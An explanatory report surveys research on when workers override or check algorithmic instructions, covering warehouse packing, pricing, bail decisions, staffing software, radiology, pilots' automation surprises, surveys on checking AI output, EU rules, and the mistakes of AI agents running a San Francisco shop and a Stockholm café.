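At the Alibaba warehouses studied by Sun and colleagues, the algorithm that generates packers' on-screen instructions is designed to fill boxes as fully as possible. Packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by switching to a larger box.

"Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription" calls a departure from the software's instructions an information deviation if the packer knew something the software didn't and therefore had a better solution. It calls the departure a complexity deviation if she was unwilling or unable to follow the instruction exactly, or used her discretion not to. Suppose the software has found a way to fit eight items into a box with a centimetre to spare. The instruction is right by the software's standard because the items do fit, but a packer with a queue of orders may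 never find the arrangement.

The box number alone doesn't show which type of deviation occurred, but the two types should follow different patterns. Information deviations should cluster on goods with wrong or incomplete descriptions, while complexity deviations should become more common as the number of items rises and the spare room in the box shrinks. Packing time is a poorer guide because, although deviations increased it, a packer who tries the small box, gives up and fetches a larger one will be slow even if the instruction was impossible to follow.

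Sun and colleagues then tested a new algorithm that predicts which packages are likely to make a packer switch to a larger box, and adjusts the prescription for those packages in advance. In a two-week experiment in 2018 with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, the company randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one, so awkward orders should have been about equally common in both groups. For the packages the new algorithm targeted, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

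The new algorithm prevented about six switches per 100 targeted packages. If the whole time saving came from those six, each avoided switch would have saved almost four-fifths of an average packing time. That is a lot for one switch, so some of the saving probably came from packers who would have followed the old instruction and struggled with a tight box. If so, the overrides exposed a problem that also slowed packers who didn't override.

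But the experiment doesn't show that the overrides were right. The algorithm learned to predict what packers do, so it could have learned a lazy habit as easily as a sensible correction. Under the old algorithm, packers didn't switch to a larger box for about 70% of the targeted packages, so the new one may sometimes use extra cardboard on packages that didn't need a larger box.

*When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2020) describes a field experiment at a company that runs drinks vending machines around Tokyo. Every week, an algorithm chose the products for each machine, then used the week's sales to update its estimates. According to a summary by Kawaguchi's university, HKUST (2023), the algorithm raised revenue in a simulation but not in the field, because workers on average didn't follow its advice. The workers had incentives to increase sales, but their main reason for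 not following the advice was the additional work, according to an earlier summary (HKUST, 2022). A worker may leave a machine as it is without judging whether the algorithm's choice was wrong.

The company's best workers were more likely to ignore the advice. They may have known more about their machines, or been more confident. Kawaguchi also asked workers to forecast the sales of new products and built their forecasts into the algorithm's starting estimates. Some workers became more willing to follow the algorithm, and high performers were then more likely than the others to follow it. This suggests that the good workers had useful information the algorithm had lacked, but people may also prefer instructions they helped to write. An experimenter could test these explanations by asking every worker for forecasts and using only half of the forecasts.

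The vending-machine algorithm was also designed to experiment, which makes a single instruction hard to judge. A worker may correctly predict that a new drink will sell badly this week, but the sales data can still improve the algorithm's later instructions. If she refuses to stock the drink, there will be no sales data to test her prediction or update the algorithm.

### Blocking some overrides

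Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, measured the value of its managers' overrides by blocking some of them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at the company. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Zalando.

Each week, an algorithm sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, each responsible for part of the product range, can replace the algorithm's price with a lower one. Their overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. A manager may know that a style of boot is going out of fashion before the sales data show it. But her discount applies in every country, including any where the boot still sells well at a higher price.

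The company already used its forecasts to predict which overrides would do badly. It ranked them by the difference between the predicted profit margin at the manager's price and the margin at the algorithm's price. The first experiment used only the bottom half of this ranking, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries, to limit the commercial risk. For 15 days the company blocked the overrides for a random selection of product groups, without telling the category managers. The second experiment lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, and blocked overrides regardless of how well they were predicted to do.

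| Overrides blocked | Effect of blocking on profit |
|---|---|
| Predicted worse half, first experiment | Rose by 237% |
| All, second experiment | No significant change |
| Predicted worse half, second experiment | Rose, but not significantly |
| Predicted better half, second experiment | Fell |

The 237% profit gain was probably moderate in absolute terms, because part of the first sample made a profit and part made a loss when the overrides took effect, leaving a small total profit for comparison. Blocking these overrides also raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%. Two weeks may be too short to judge that trade-off, because managers often discount products to clear excess stock, and unsold clothes may cost the company money later.

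Zalando could partly predict which overrides would help. This counts against the idea that good overrides depend on what only the manager knows, because the company made the predictions with its own forecasts. Huelden and colleagues point to limits on the algorithm, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. Managers can exceed these limits, and sometimes the forecasts also favour doing so. In those cases, the manager's willingness to exceed the limit may have mattered as much as any knowledge of fashion.

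### Missing outcomes in bail decisions

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If she detains someone whom an algorithm recommended releasing, he can't miss a court date, so she never learns whether he would have turned up.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) evaluates such overrides in 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report that scored the defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of failing to appear in court and for the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. These were recommendations rather than orders, and judges could override them for any reason. The system was also fairly transparent, because judges were trained in the scoring and could see every factor it used. They overrode 12%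 of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

A fair comparison has to allow for leniency. A judge who releases more people will usually release riskier ones, so a higher rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) doesn't prove that she is worse at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

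effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants and 18% of those released misbehave. The researchers find the risk score at which the algorithm would also release 80%. They then need the misconduct rate for everyone at or below that score, but judges detained some of those people, so their outcomes are unknown. It helps that defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges more or less at random, so different judges see similar groups.

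Suppose, within this low-scoring group, judges who release 80% see a misconduct rate of 14%, and judges who release 90% see a rate of 15%. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% gives 16%, an estimate of the misconduct rate if the algorithm released them all. The judge's rate was 18%, so her discretion added 2 percentage points.

Angelova and colleagues used the random assignment to estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they ignored it and assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, and nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

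The method assumes that the line continues as expected and that judges try to minimise misconduct, as the law required. Several other ways of drawing the line and several definitions of misconduct gave similar results. The results were too imprecise to identify individual judges reliably, so the court couldn't have used them to decide which judges should keep the power to override.

### What the better judges used

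The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They had similar demographics, politics and years of experience to the rest, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar in the data the algorithm used.

Economists use the term private information for what a decision-maker knows and the algorithm doesn't take into account. To test whether the better judges used it well, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted judges' decisions from the algorithm's own data. If the judges had used only that data, they should have done about as well as the model. The better judges did clearly better than the model's imitation of them, while the other judges did worse than its imitation of them.

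Private information is a cue only if it is related to whether the instruction is wrong. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to race and other demographic factors. Court records also showed that the less accurate judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address and too little on aggravating factors, such as a threat to a witness. Much of this private information was in the same report as the score, and judges usually decided before the hearing, so the better judges' advantage didn't depend on seeing the defendant in person.

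The less accurate judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, they released fewer other defendants. The drop reached about 12 percentage points, according to a graph in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by NBER, the research organisation that issued the working paper. Releasing fewer defendants made no detectable difference to the misconduct rate, so the outcome of one release was a poor guide to the next.

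Personal consequences also affect how often judges follow recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct barely changed. Overrides can therefore become less frequent even when the algorithm hasn't improved.

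Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright considers this consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of certain decisions for judges. For example, a judge may expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it.

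### Amazon's plan to enforce staffing instructions

An employer who distrusts overrides may try to prevent them. In July 2026, Business Insider reported, based on internal documents and Slack messages, that Amazon planned to do this with software that decides where warehouse staff should work. Later accounts, such as IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), in Chinese, and HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, in Spanish, repeat that report without independently confirming it.

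One of Amazon's tools rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move to busier areas, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), a summary of an earlier Business Insider report. The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon called these figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

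Some managers kept overriding the software or asked engineers to switch it off. HuffPost relays their complaint that it removed staff when parcel numbers dipped briefly, although work could return within minutes. One manager pointed out that the software didn't distinguish between a tall, heavy man and a small woman of 67 when someone had to chase parcels. According to newmoney's *Amazon*, a Greek account, another manager asked for the pilot to be turned off immediately and promised to explain later. Minutes later, a product manager agreed to disable enforcement temporarily.

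Other overrides had less to do with detecting errors. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that managers worried the software would leave their own areas short of staff. A manager can protect her own area at the expense of the whole warehouse. IT之家 reports that the documents also described overstaffing and altered time records that hid hours worked.

Amazon's planners concluded that recommendations were not enough and made enforcement their goal for 2026. They argued that nobody could meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. Amazon told Business Insider that the story's premise was incorrect. It said it was testing the technology at a small number of US sites, where managers still made the final staffing decisions and the software only gave them better information. According to Amazon, some of the reported views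 came from an early planning document that didn't reflect the current system, and the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. Amazon said it would refine the tools before any wider rollout.

The planners are partly right about measurement. When managers override an instruction, Amazon can't observe what would have happened if they had obeyed. But it could find out by enforcing a random share of instructions, much as Zalando blocked a random share of overrides. Enforcing every instruction would leave Amazon with no record of how the managers' choices would have turned out. It would also discourage managers from proposing changes, so Amazon would lose evidence about which instructions looked wrong to people on the floor.

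*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a similar comparison, an experiment in which Peru's environmental enforcement agency randomly gave analysts lists of cases drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. The managers had used their discretion to match cases with analysts, much as Amazon's managers say they consider who is good at chasing parcels. Enforcement cases move far more slowly than parcels, so the result may not apply to a warehouse, but it shows that replacing managers' judgement can make staffing decisions worse.

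### When an override carries information

An override is good evidence of an error when the worker has information the system lacks and has learned from earlier choices how to interpret that information. The jobs in these studies differ in both respects.

| Worker | What the worker may know that the system doesn't | The most the worker can learn afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Packer | The real size and shape of the goods | Whether they fit the prescribed box, if she tried it first |
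| Vending-machine worker | What customers at a particular machine buy | Sales of the products she stocked |
| Category manager | Changes in fashion | Sales at the price she set |
| Bail judge | Mental health, substance abuse, financial resources | The conduct of people she released |

The packer is best placed to detect errors because she can sometimes see the results of both following an instruction and overriding it. If she tries the prescribed box, can't close it and fetches a larger one, she has tested the instruction and found it wrong. A judge has no equivalent test for a defendant she detains. This may help explain why the better judges had no more experience than the others, since practice teaches less when half of the mistakes are invisible.

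The evidence that private information helps workers is stronger than the evidence that learning how their choices turned out helps them. Angelova and colleagues directly tested whether judges used information beyond the algorithm's data, but none of these field studies randomly varied whether workers learned the outcomes of their choices. The best evidence that learning outcomes helps comes from the students who received advice from a consistently wrong assistant. Most of them stopped following it only when they learned the right answers.

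An employer can supply some of the missing outcomes. A warehouse could take a random sample of overridden orders and have someone try the prescribed box. It would also need to check a random sample of obeyed orders, because wrong instructions that packers followed don't appear among the overrides. With both samples, it could estimate the two follow rates and see whether its packers are more like those in warehouse A or B. If it also told the packers what it found, they could learn which of their reasons for taking a larger box were good.

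## What workers report: interviews, workplace observation and surveys

Interviews and surveys can show what an override log doesn't record, such as why a packer took a larger box or followed an instruction she knew was wrong. Her answers depend on what she noticed, what she remembers and how much she is willing to admit.

### Who has to justify the decision

Lee and colleagues interviewed each of their 16 participants at work for about an hour and a half and had them demonstrate the system they used. They then sorted the systems into roles according to who made the decision and who had to answer for it.

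| Role of the system | Participants | Who decides | What a worker can do about a suspected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 physicians | The physician | Overrule the system |
| Arbiter | 5 bank staff | The system | Explain the decision to the customer, with little chance of correcting it |
| Manager | 5 workers in various jobs | The system, by default | Depart from the instruction and justify doing so |

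The packer's software is closest to the manager role, and only five participants worked with a system of that kind: two crew members at chains, a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply chain analyst. The recruiting director said that his team usually followed the AI's recommendation unless somebody had a very strong reason not to. He said that once the recommendation had appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

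Having to justify departing from an instruction can stop a worker from acting on a well-founded suspicion. Suppose that fetching a larger box takes the packer 20 seconds and saves her ten minutes of repacking if the prescribed box is wrong. She should fetch it whenever she thinks the chance of an error is above about 3%. If she must also spend five minutes explaining herself each time, that threshold rises to about 53%.

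Supervision can change compliance even when the software stays the same. One crew member said that somebody came in once a week to check that staff were following the system. Another said that an inspector would nag the staff, who would comply for a while and then go back to working as they preferred. An override log from that workplace would probably show fewer overrides after each visit.

The supply chain analyst, however, complained that people who ignored the system disrupted everyone else's work. A worker usually sees only her own task, so an instruction that looks wrong to her may be right for the whole operation. Similarly, the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen couldn't see the order that the other aircraft had received.

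Bank staff had less power to act on their doubts. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed medical problems or natural disasters. They thought the software had missed these circumstances, but they had few ways to record an exception or change the result. A loan officer described two friends with very similar finances, only one of whom got a loan. The different outcomes suggest that one of the decisions may be wrong, but they don't show which one, and the friends may have differed in a way the officer couldn't see.

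Lee and colleagues call this mismatch accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers answer for outcomes a system has largely decided. They also cite research by Özdemir and colleagues on frontline supervisors, who take the blame for results they can neither fully understand nor contest. A worker in this position has a strong motive to detect errors but may benefit little from doing so.

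The interviews can't show that the system's role caused these differences, because each role came mainly from one industry. Physicians, for example, may challenge software more freely because of their training and professional standing. All the participants worked in the United States, where labour protections differ from those in many other countries. The researchers asked about working with AI in general and didn't measure how many errors participants caught.

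### Patterns and colleagues

Workers often became suspicious of a system after watching it for some time. A crew member at a multinational chain wondered why the software always put the same colleague at the bar. He thought it might be choosing the fastest or best worker, but he couldn't tell.

A single assignment gives almost no evidence about this. If the software assigned three people to three stations at random, the same person would get the bar every shift in about one of every 81 five-shift runs. Such a run would suggest that the assignments weren't random, but there could still be a good reason for them. To judge that reason, the crew member would need to see the rule for allocating stations and a record of past assignments. Neither an explanation of today's assignment, such as "bar needs one person", nor a confidence figure would help him.

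Most of the experiments with planted errors test people on one answer at a time, so they reveal little about how workers detect an unfair or faulty pattern. A pattern can be hard to notice when a worker rarely sees the cases it affects. If the software chooses a poor box for every umbrella, for example, a packer who handles one umbrella a week may attribute each bad fit to chance.

She could find the pattern much faster by sharing what she sees with other packers. If 20 packers each handle one umbrella a week, together they see as many in a week as one packer sees in nearly five months. A colleague can also help her work out whether the error is hers by trying to fit the same goods into the same box.

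Some workers had lost these conversations when software took over part of a manager's job. The crew member who wondered about the bar said he missed his connections with managers and other workers. Lee and colleagues report that managers and peers had previously answered questions, negotiated exceptions and taught newcomers how the workplace operated. They didn't test whether staff caught fewer mistakes afterwards, but that seems likely, since an employee with nobody to ask can judge the system only from her own cases.

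Workers can also hide their disagreement. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Cheon and Erickson of warehouse workers who played "work games", undermining the company's metrics while appearing to comply. An employer who looked only at those metrics might conclude that the workers agreed with the system.

### Questioning a system from outside

A worker with nobody to ask can still test an opaque system by comparing its output with her own judgement. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital who used AI tools to help assess breast cancer, lung cancer and children's bone age. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first impressions and came without an explanation, which made the radiologists less certain.

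Radiologists in only one of the three departments regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements. They put effort into relating the AI's claim to their own knowledge of the case, which Lebovitz and colleagues call interrogation practices. Radiologists in the other two departments didn't do this and didn't use the AI's results in their decisions.

A radiologist who ignores a system avoids its errors but also loses its correct findings. Questioning each result gives her a chance to tell its correct findings from its errors. The study can't show how often she would succeed, because it examined how radiologists reached their judgements rather than how many were right.

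Lack of time probably limits this kind of questioning. A radiologist may be able to look again at a spot the AI has marked on an image, but a packer with a queue of orders has only a few seconds, and her screen doesn't show which measurement led to the box number.

One radiologist told Lee and colleagues that questioning the AI would be easier if it warned him when a scan differed from the data it had learned from, or when features of the scan, such as slice thickness, might limit its performance. Such a warning directs attention to a particular weakness, as the notice about an unusual apartment did in the pricing experiment. He also thought experts and trainees needed different information. Experts in the study wanted brief signals that would support or challenge a view they already had, whereas trainees needed fuller reasons to learn how to form one.

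Platform workers have a harder task, because they have to work out what the algorithm is doing as well as whether it is right. In *Algorithm Sensemaking*, Möhlmann, Alves de Lima Salge and Marabelli (2023) studied how workers on the Uber platform do this. They built on psychologist Karl Weick's theory that people act and attend to what happens, choose an interpretation, and keep it as a guide to later events. They describe a corresponding process for algorithms, made up of focused enactment, selection modes and retention sources. They conclude that this process helps workers keep up with the algorithm's instructions and links the tensions workers perceive at work to how they respond.

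A worker can follow this process carefully and still reach a false conclusion. Suppose a driver suspects that his app sends him to areas with too few passengers. He follows its directions on some evenings, ignores them on others and compares his earnings. If his earnings typically vary by $20 from one evening to the next, and following the app actually lowers them by $5, he would need about 130 evenings of each kind to see the difference clearly. By then the company may have changed the algorithm. If he compares only a couple of weeks, chance variation in his earnings could easily lead him to think a good instruction was bad.

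### A shop and a café run by AI agents

In April 2026, staff at two small businesses began taking instructions from language models. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, put an agent called Luna in charge of Andon Market, a shop in the same city, and another called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, hired the staff and set the opening hours. Mona handles nearly everything at the café except making and serving the coffee, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*.

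The company and news outlets have described many of the agents' mistakes, but have less often recorded how anyone discovered them.

| Mistake | Who noticed | How |
|---|---|---|
| Luna scheduled no staff for the shop's second day | Unknown | Unknown |
| Luna scheduled an Andon Labs employee for a Sunday when that person wasn't due to work | Unknown | Unknown |
| Luna lost track of its own attendance policy | Andon Labs | Unknown |
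| Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove | Café staff | They knew they couldn't cook them |
| Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven | Café staff | They knew the eggs would probably explode |

Moneywise reports both of Luna's scheduling mistakes. After the first, according to The Next Web, Luna emailed every employee to ask somebody to come in. Neither account mentions whether a person had pointed out the gap. If employees could see only their own shifts, the gap would have looked to them like an ordinary day off. The person booked for the Sunday was more likely to notice the mistake, since people usually know when they are due to work, but there is no record of what that person did.

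The forgotten attendance policy contributed to the shop's best-known decision, the dismissal of an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training, but it had lost track of the policy it had written months earlier. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna first recommended a formal warning, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*. When the company asked it to consider the employee's suitability more carefully, Luna recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out.

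Reviewers at Andon Labs caught an omission, but their questions may also have influenced the final recommendation, because a language model may treat a second, more pointed question as a hint that its first answer was wrong. The reviewers therefore weren't a fully independent check on that recommendation.

Staff at the shop sometimes lacked the authority to work around a failure. The Next Web describes a visit in June by two people from a digital psychiatry division at a Boston hospital, who tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee couldn't accept cash or any other payment because nobody had authorised it.

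The clearest record of workers catching an AI agent's errors is Andon Labs' account of a Stockholm café, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Mona, the agent, ordered eggs, and the staff objected to the order and then to Mona's proposed solution. They knew what equipment the café had and how eggs behave in a hot oven, so they could spot both errors without knowing why Mona had ordered the eggs. They could also reply to Mona, whereas a packer who gets instructions on a screen usually can't report that an umbrella is too long.

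The staff later put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called it the "Hall of Shame". Barista Kajetan Grzelczak told AFP, in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop*, that ordering wasn't Mona's strong point. The shelf let staff and customers judge Mona from many mistakes together instead of a single odd delivery.

However, a shelf can't display items that Mona failed to order. PC Gamer, relaying an Associated Press report, lists 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves among Mona's orders. It also describes days when Mona ordered no bread and the café had no sandwiches. An employer who judged Mona by the shelf would count the excess orders and overlook these omissions.

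These examples also come through a company with an interest in publicity. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes Andon Market as having no clear purpose beyond marketing for Andon Labs. An order for eggs that nobody can cook probably makes a better story than a slightly inefficient schedule, so the published mistakes are likely to be more obvious than the agents' usual ones.

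Accounts also differ on how much the agents do alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a page written in Luna's voice, says most of its daily decisions happen without human input, but The Next Web concludes that every important decision followed a human prompt. It is also unclear which model Luna runs on. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while a post by Andon Labs, reproduced by the Indian newspaper Sakshi, says Luna was using Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal.

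Staff in these businesses probably also risked less by objecting than many workers do. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, and that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour protection authorities. The café's AI manager can't dismiss a barista without human approval, which makes it safer for staff there to criticize its orders.

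### Pilots' most recent surprise

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, analysed questionnaires from 200 Dutch airline pilots. Of these pilots, 180 described the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" and answered questions about how they had discovered the problem and what had caused it.

De Boer and Dekker used the answers to compare two explanations of automation surprise. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, people trust automation too much and pay it too little attention. In Rankin, Woltjer and Field's account, pilots continually fit what they see into their current understanding, and are surprised when the mismatch between the two becomes too large to ignore.

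| Question | Expected if pilots are complacent | Expected if pilots are revising their understanding | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did you discover it? | An alert or colleague pointed it out | The pilot noticed | 89% noticed it themselves, an alert warned 7%, and a colleague told 5% |
| Did your trust fall? | Considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, and 9% a reduction in the upper half of the scale |
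| What caused it? | Too much trust or poor awareness | Poor knowledge of the system | 63% chose system malfunction as one cause |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that the answers fit Rankin and colleagues' model better. That is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the percentages suggest.

In the survey, pilots reported noticing a problem themselves about 18 times as often as they reported a colleague pointing it out. This imbalance is odd for aircraft with two pilots. If one pilot notices a problem and tells the other, and both later describe the event, one will report noticing it and the other will report being told. The two answers should therefore be about equally common, apart from events that both pilots noticed at once. Pilots may remember their own discoveries better, or they may not count an event as a surprise if a colleague calmly explains it. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge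 that memory or self-esteem could have affected the answers, though they consider this slightly far-fetched.

Workers who notice a problem themselves may still notice it too late. In the simulator study of Boeing 747-400 pilots, many of those who had missed the wrong mode were surprised when the aircraft failed to descend. They could truthfully have reported in a survey that they had discovered the problem themselves.

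The result for trust also has an ordinary explanation. Respondents reported an average of about three surprises a year, and the typical respondent made 28 flights a month, so a surprise came roughly once in a hundred flights. A pilot who already knows this has little reason to trust the automation less after another surprise. Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that a single failure can greatly reduce trust applies most naturally to someone who has seen few failures.

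The findings about causes depend heavily on interpretation. De Boer and Dekker argue that real malfunctions are rare in certified aircraft, so most pilots who chose "system malfunction" probably misunderstood a system that was working correctly. That is plausible, but it reinterprets the pilots' most common answer as something they didn't say. Pilots also cited too much trust more often than the paper's figure of 12% suggests. Thirty-eight pilots chose it, which is 21% of the 180 events. The 12% appears to be its share of all 315 reasons given, since pilots could choose more than one.

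A complacent pilot may not know that he was complacent, because he can't remember a display he didn't look at in the way he can remember pressing the wrong button. Self-reports will therefore tend to understate inattention, whichever model is correct.

The survey suggests that most surprises are harmless. In 90% of the events, the aircraft didn't enter an undesired state, and only one event led to reported damage. Pilots evidently recover from many errors that accident investigators never see, although those who volunteered for the survey may have had more memorable surprises than other pilots.

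### How many people check

Researchers who survey people about generative AI (AI that writes text or makes images) usually ask whether they check its output. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. The sample represented the general public, and only 46% of respondents used generative AI for work. The researchers asked an open question about whether people checked results, and if so, why and how, and received 890 usable answers.

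Three-quarters of those answers described checking at least sometimes, but only 13% of people wrote that they always checked, and 24% that they rarely or never did. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, such as websites or a human expert. Others may have done this without mentioning it.

People's reasons for checking or not checking resemble the benefits and drawbacks in the theory of checking. Some checked because they were responsible for the result, might embarrass themselves or had to follow a company policy. Others thought checking defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Some checked at first but stopped because the answers seemed good, though they may have missed early errors.

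About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious, seemed absurd or contradicted what they knew. This can be an efficient use of limited time, but it works only if wrong answers tend to look worse than right ones. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who rely on suspicion may not check outputs that contain only subtle errors.

They also asked people to mark phrases they liked or disliked in notices about AI. People preferred being reminded to check the results over being told that AI makes mistakes, and some wanted to know which kinds of answer were less reliable. The researchers, who work for Google and the research institute of the Ad Council, a US non-profit advertising organisation, recommend clear advice on how to check. However, the exercise measured which notices people liked, and those notices may not help people find errors.

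Surveys of workers give very different figures. *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* (Cawley, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 UK workers by the polling company Censuswide. Only 24% verified the answers they got from AI, 39% had acted on a wrong answer, and 35% had received no training. O'Reilly, which commissioned the survey, sells technology training and benefits if employers conclude that their staff need it. The survey can't show that training would help, since it didn't compare similar workers with and without training.

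Other sponsors have reported survey results that suit their own products. Quinn reports a Censuswide survey of 1,000 decision-makers for UnlikelyAI, an AI company that presents distrust of existing models as a costly problem. In it, 99% claimed that their staff regularly checked the output of language models. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* describes a survey of UK business leaders by GWI, which sells consumer survey data. GWI's chief executive recommended grounding decisions in evidence from real people.

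| Survey | Who answered | Reported checking |
|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | US adults | 75% at least sometimes |
| Cawley | UK workers | 24% verify answers |
| Quinn | Decision-makers, about their staff | 99% say staff regularly check |
| ITPro | UK business leaders | 29% most of the time, 31% only occasionally |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the questions the surveys asked. The decision-makers were describing their staff, and may not know what the staff do or may not want to admit that nobody checks. UnlikelyAI's survey counted everything from a quick look to redoing the whole task as a check, and even counted ignoring the output. A worker who glanced at an answer could therefore count as a checker in one survey but not in another. Desmarais (2025), in *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust*, reports that an earlier survey of more than 48,000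 people in 47 countries, by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, found that most employees used AI without fact-checking the results.

Checking with a second AI may also give false reassurance. In the GWI survey, 36% of business leaders compared one tool's answer with another's. If both tools learned the same mistake from similar data, they will give the same wrong answer, much as the Royal Majesty's autopilot and GPS receiver both showed the same wrong position.

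Almost all these people had asked an AI a question and could disregard the answer, so the figures are a poor guide to how often workers check instructions. ITPro also cites a somewhat more relevant survey by ISC2, a cybersecurity organisation, in which nine in ten cybersecurity professionals said that actions recommended by AI had led to incorrect outcomes. This is a share of professionals, not of recommendations, so it doesn't measure how often the advice was wrong or how many bad recommendations they rejected.

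### Legal rights to reasons and human review

A worker who suspects an error may need a legal right to find out more. In the European Union, the Platform Work Directive gives people who work through digital labour platforms a right to an explanation of decisions that an automated system makes or supports. They can also ask the platform to review a decision, and it must reply in writing within two weeks. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

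Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so what a driver can demand in practice that month depends on whether his country has met the deadline and how it has worded the rules. The directive doesn't cover a packer who is an ordinary warehouse employee.

Article 14 of the AI Act applies more widely but benefits workers less directly. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override an output. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 according to The National Law Review, postponed these duties for high-risk workplace systems to 2 December 2027.

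Even then, Article 14 may not help the packer. The act's list of high-risk workplace systems includes those that allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits. That probably doesn't cover software that chooses a box from the size of the goods, though it might cover software that decides which packer should work at the busiest station.

A right to an explanation makes checking easier, but only for workers who already have a reason to ask. It also works better for lasting decisions than for quick ones. A suspended driver can wait two weeks for a reply, though he may lose a lot of income. A packer needs an answer about the box before the parcel leaves.

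### Errors that nobody reports

Workers can report only the errors they notice. Suppose two packers use the same software and each receives 50 wrong instructions in a month. One notices 40 and the other notices five. If a surveyor asks how often the software makes mistakes, the more observant packer will report far more. Complaints about the software might therefore rise after a company trains its staff to catch errors.

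Survey totals include some errors that workers noticed only in hindsight. The 39% of UK workers who had acted on a wrong answer must have learned later that it was wrong, perhaps from a customer or a colleague. Workers who never get such feedback can't report these errors, however often they make them. A low number of reported mistakes may therefore mean that workers are careful, that the system is reliable or that nobody in the workplace learns the results.

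Workers' reports are more useful for explaining why people don't act on errors they notice. A worker may have a good reason that her final action doesn't reveal, like the experts who recognised a bad score but left their own rating unchanged. She can tell an interviewer that she expected a reprimand, thought a colleague would deal with the problem or had no authority to change the result.

An employer can estimate how many errors the workers missed by adding a second, independent check. Suppose packers report 20 wrong boxes in a batch of orders. Inspectors then examine the same batch without seeing those reports and find 25 wrong boxes, including ten that the packers reported. The packers therefore caught 40% of the errors the inspectors found. If their 20 reports were also 40% of all the errors, the batch contained about 50 wrong boxes. Together the two groups found 35, so both missed about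 15.

Ecologists use this method to estimate how many animals live in an area from the number they catch twice. It assumes that the inspectors are as likely to find an error the packers missed as one the packers caught. But both groups tend to miss a box that is only slightly too small, so the true number of errors is probably higher than 50.
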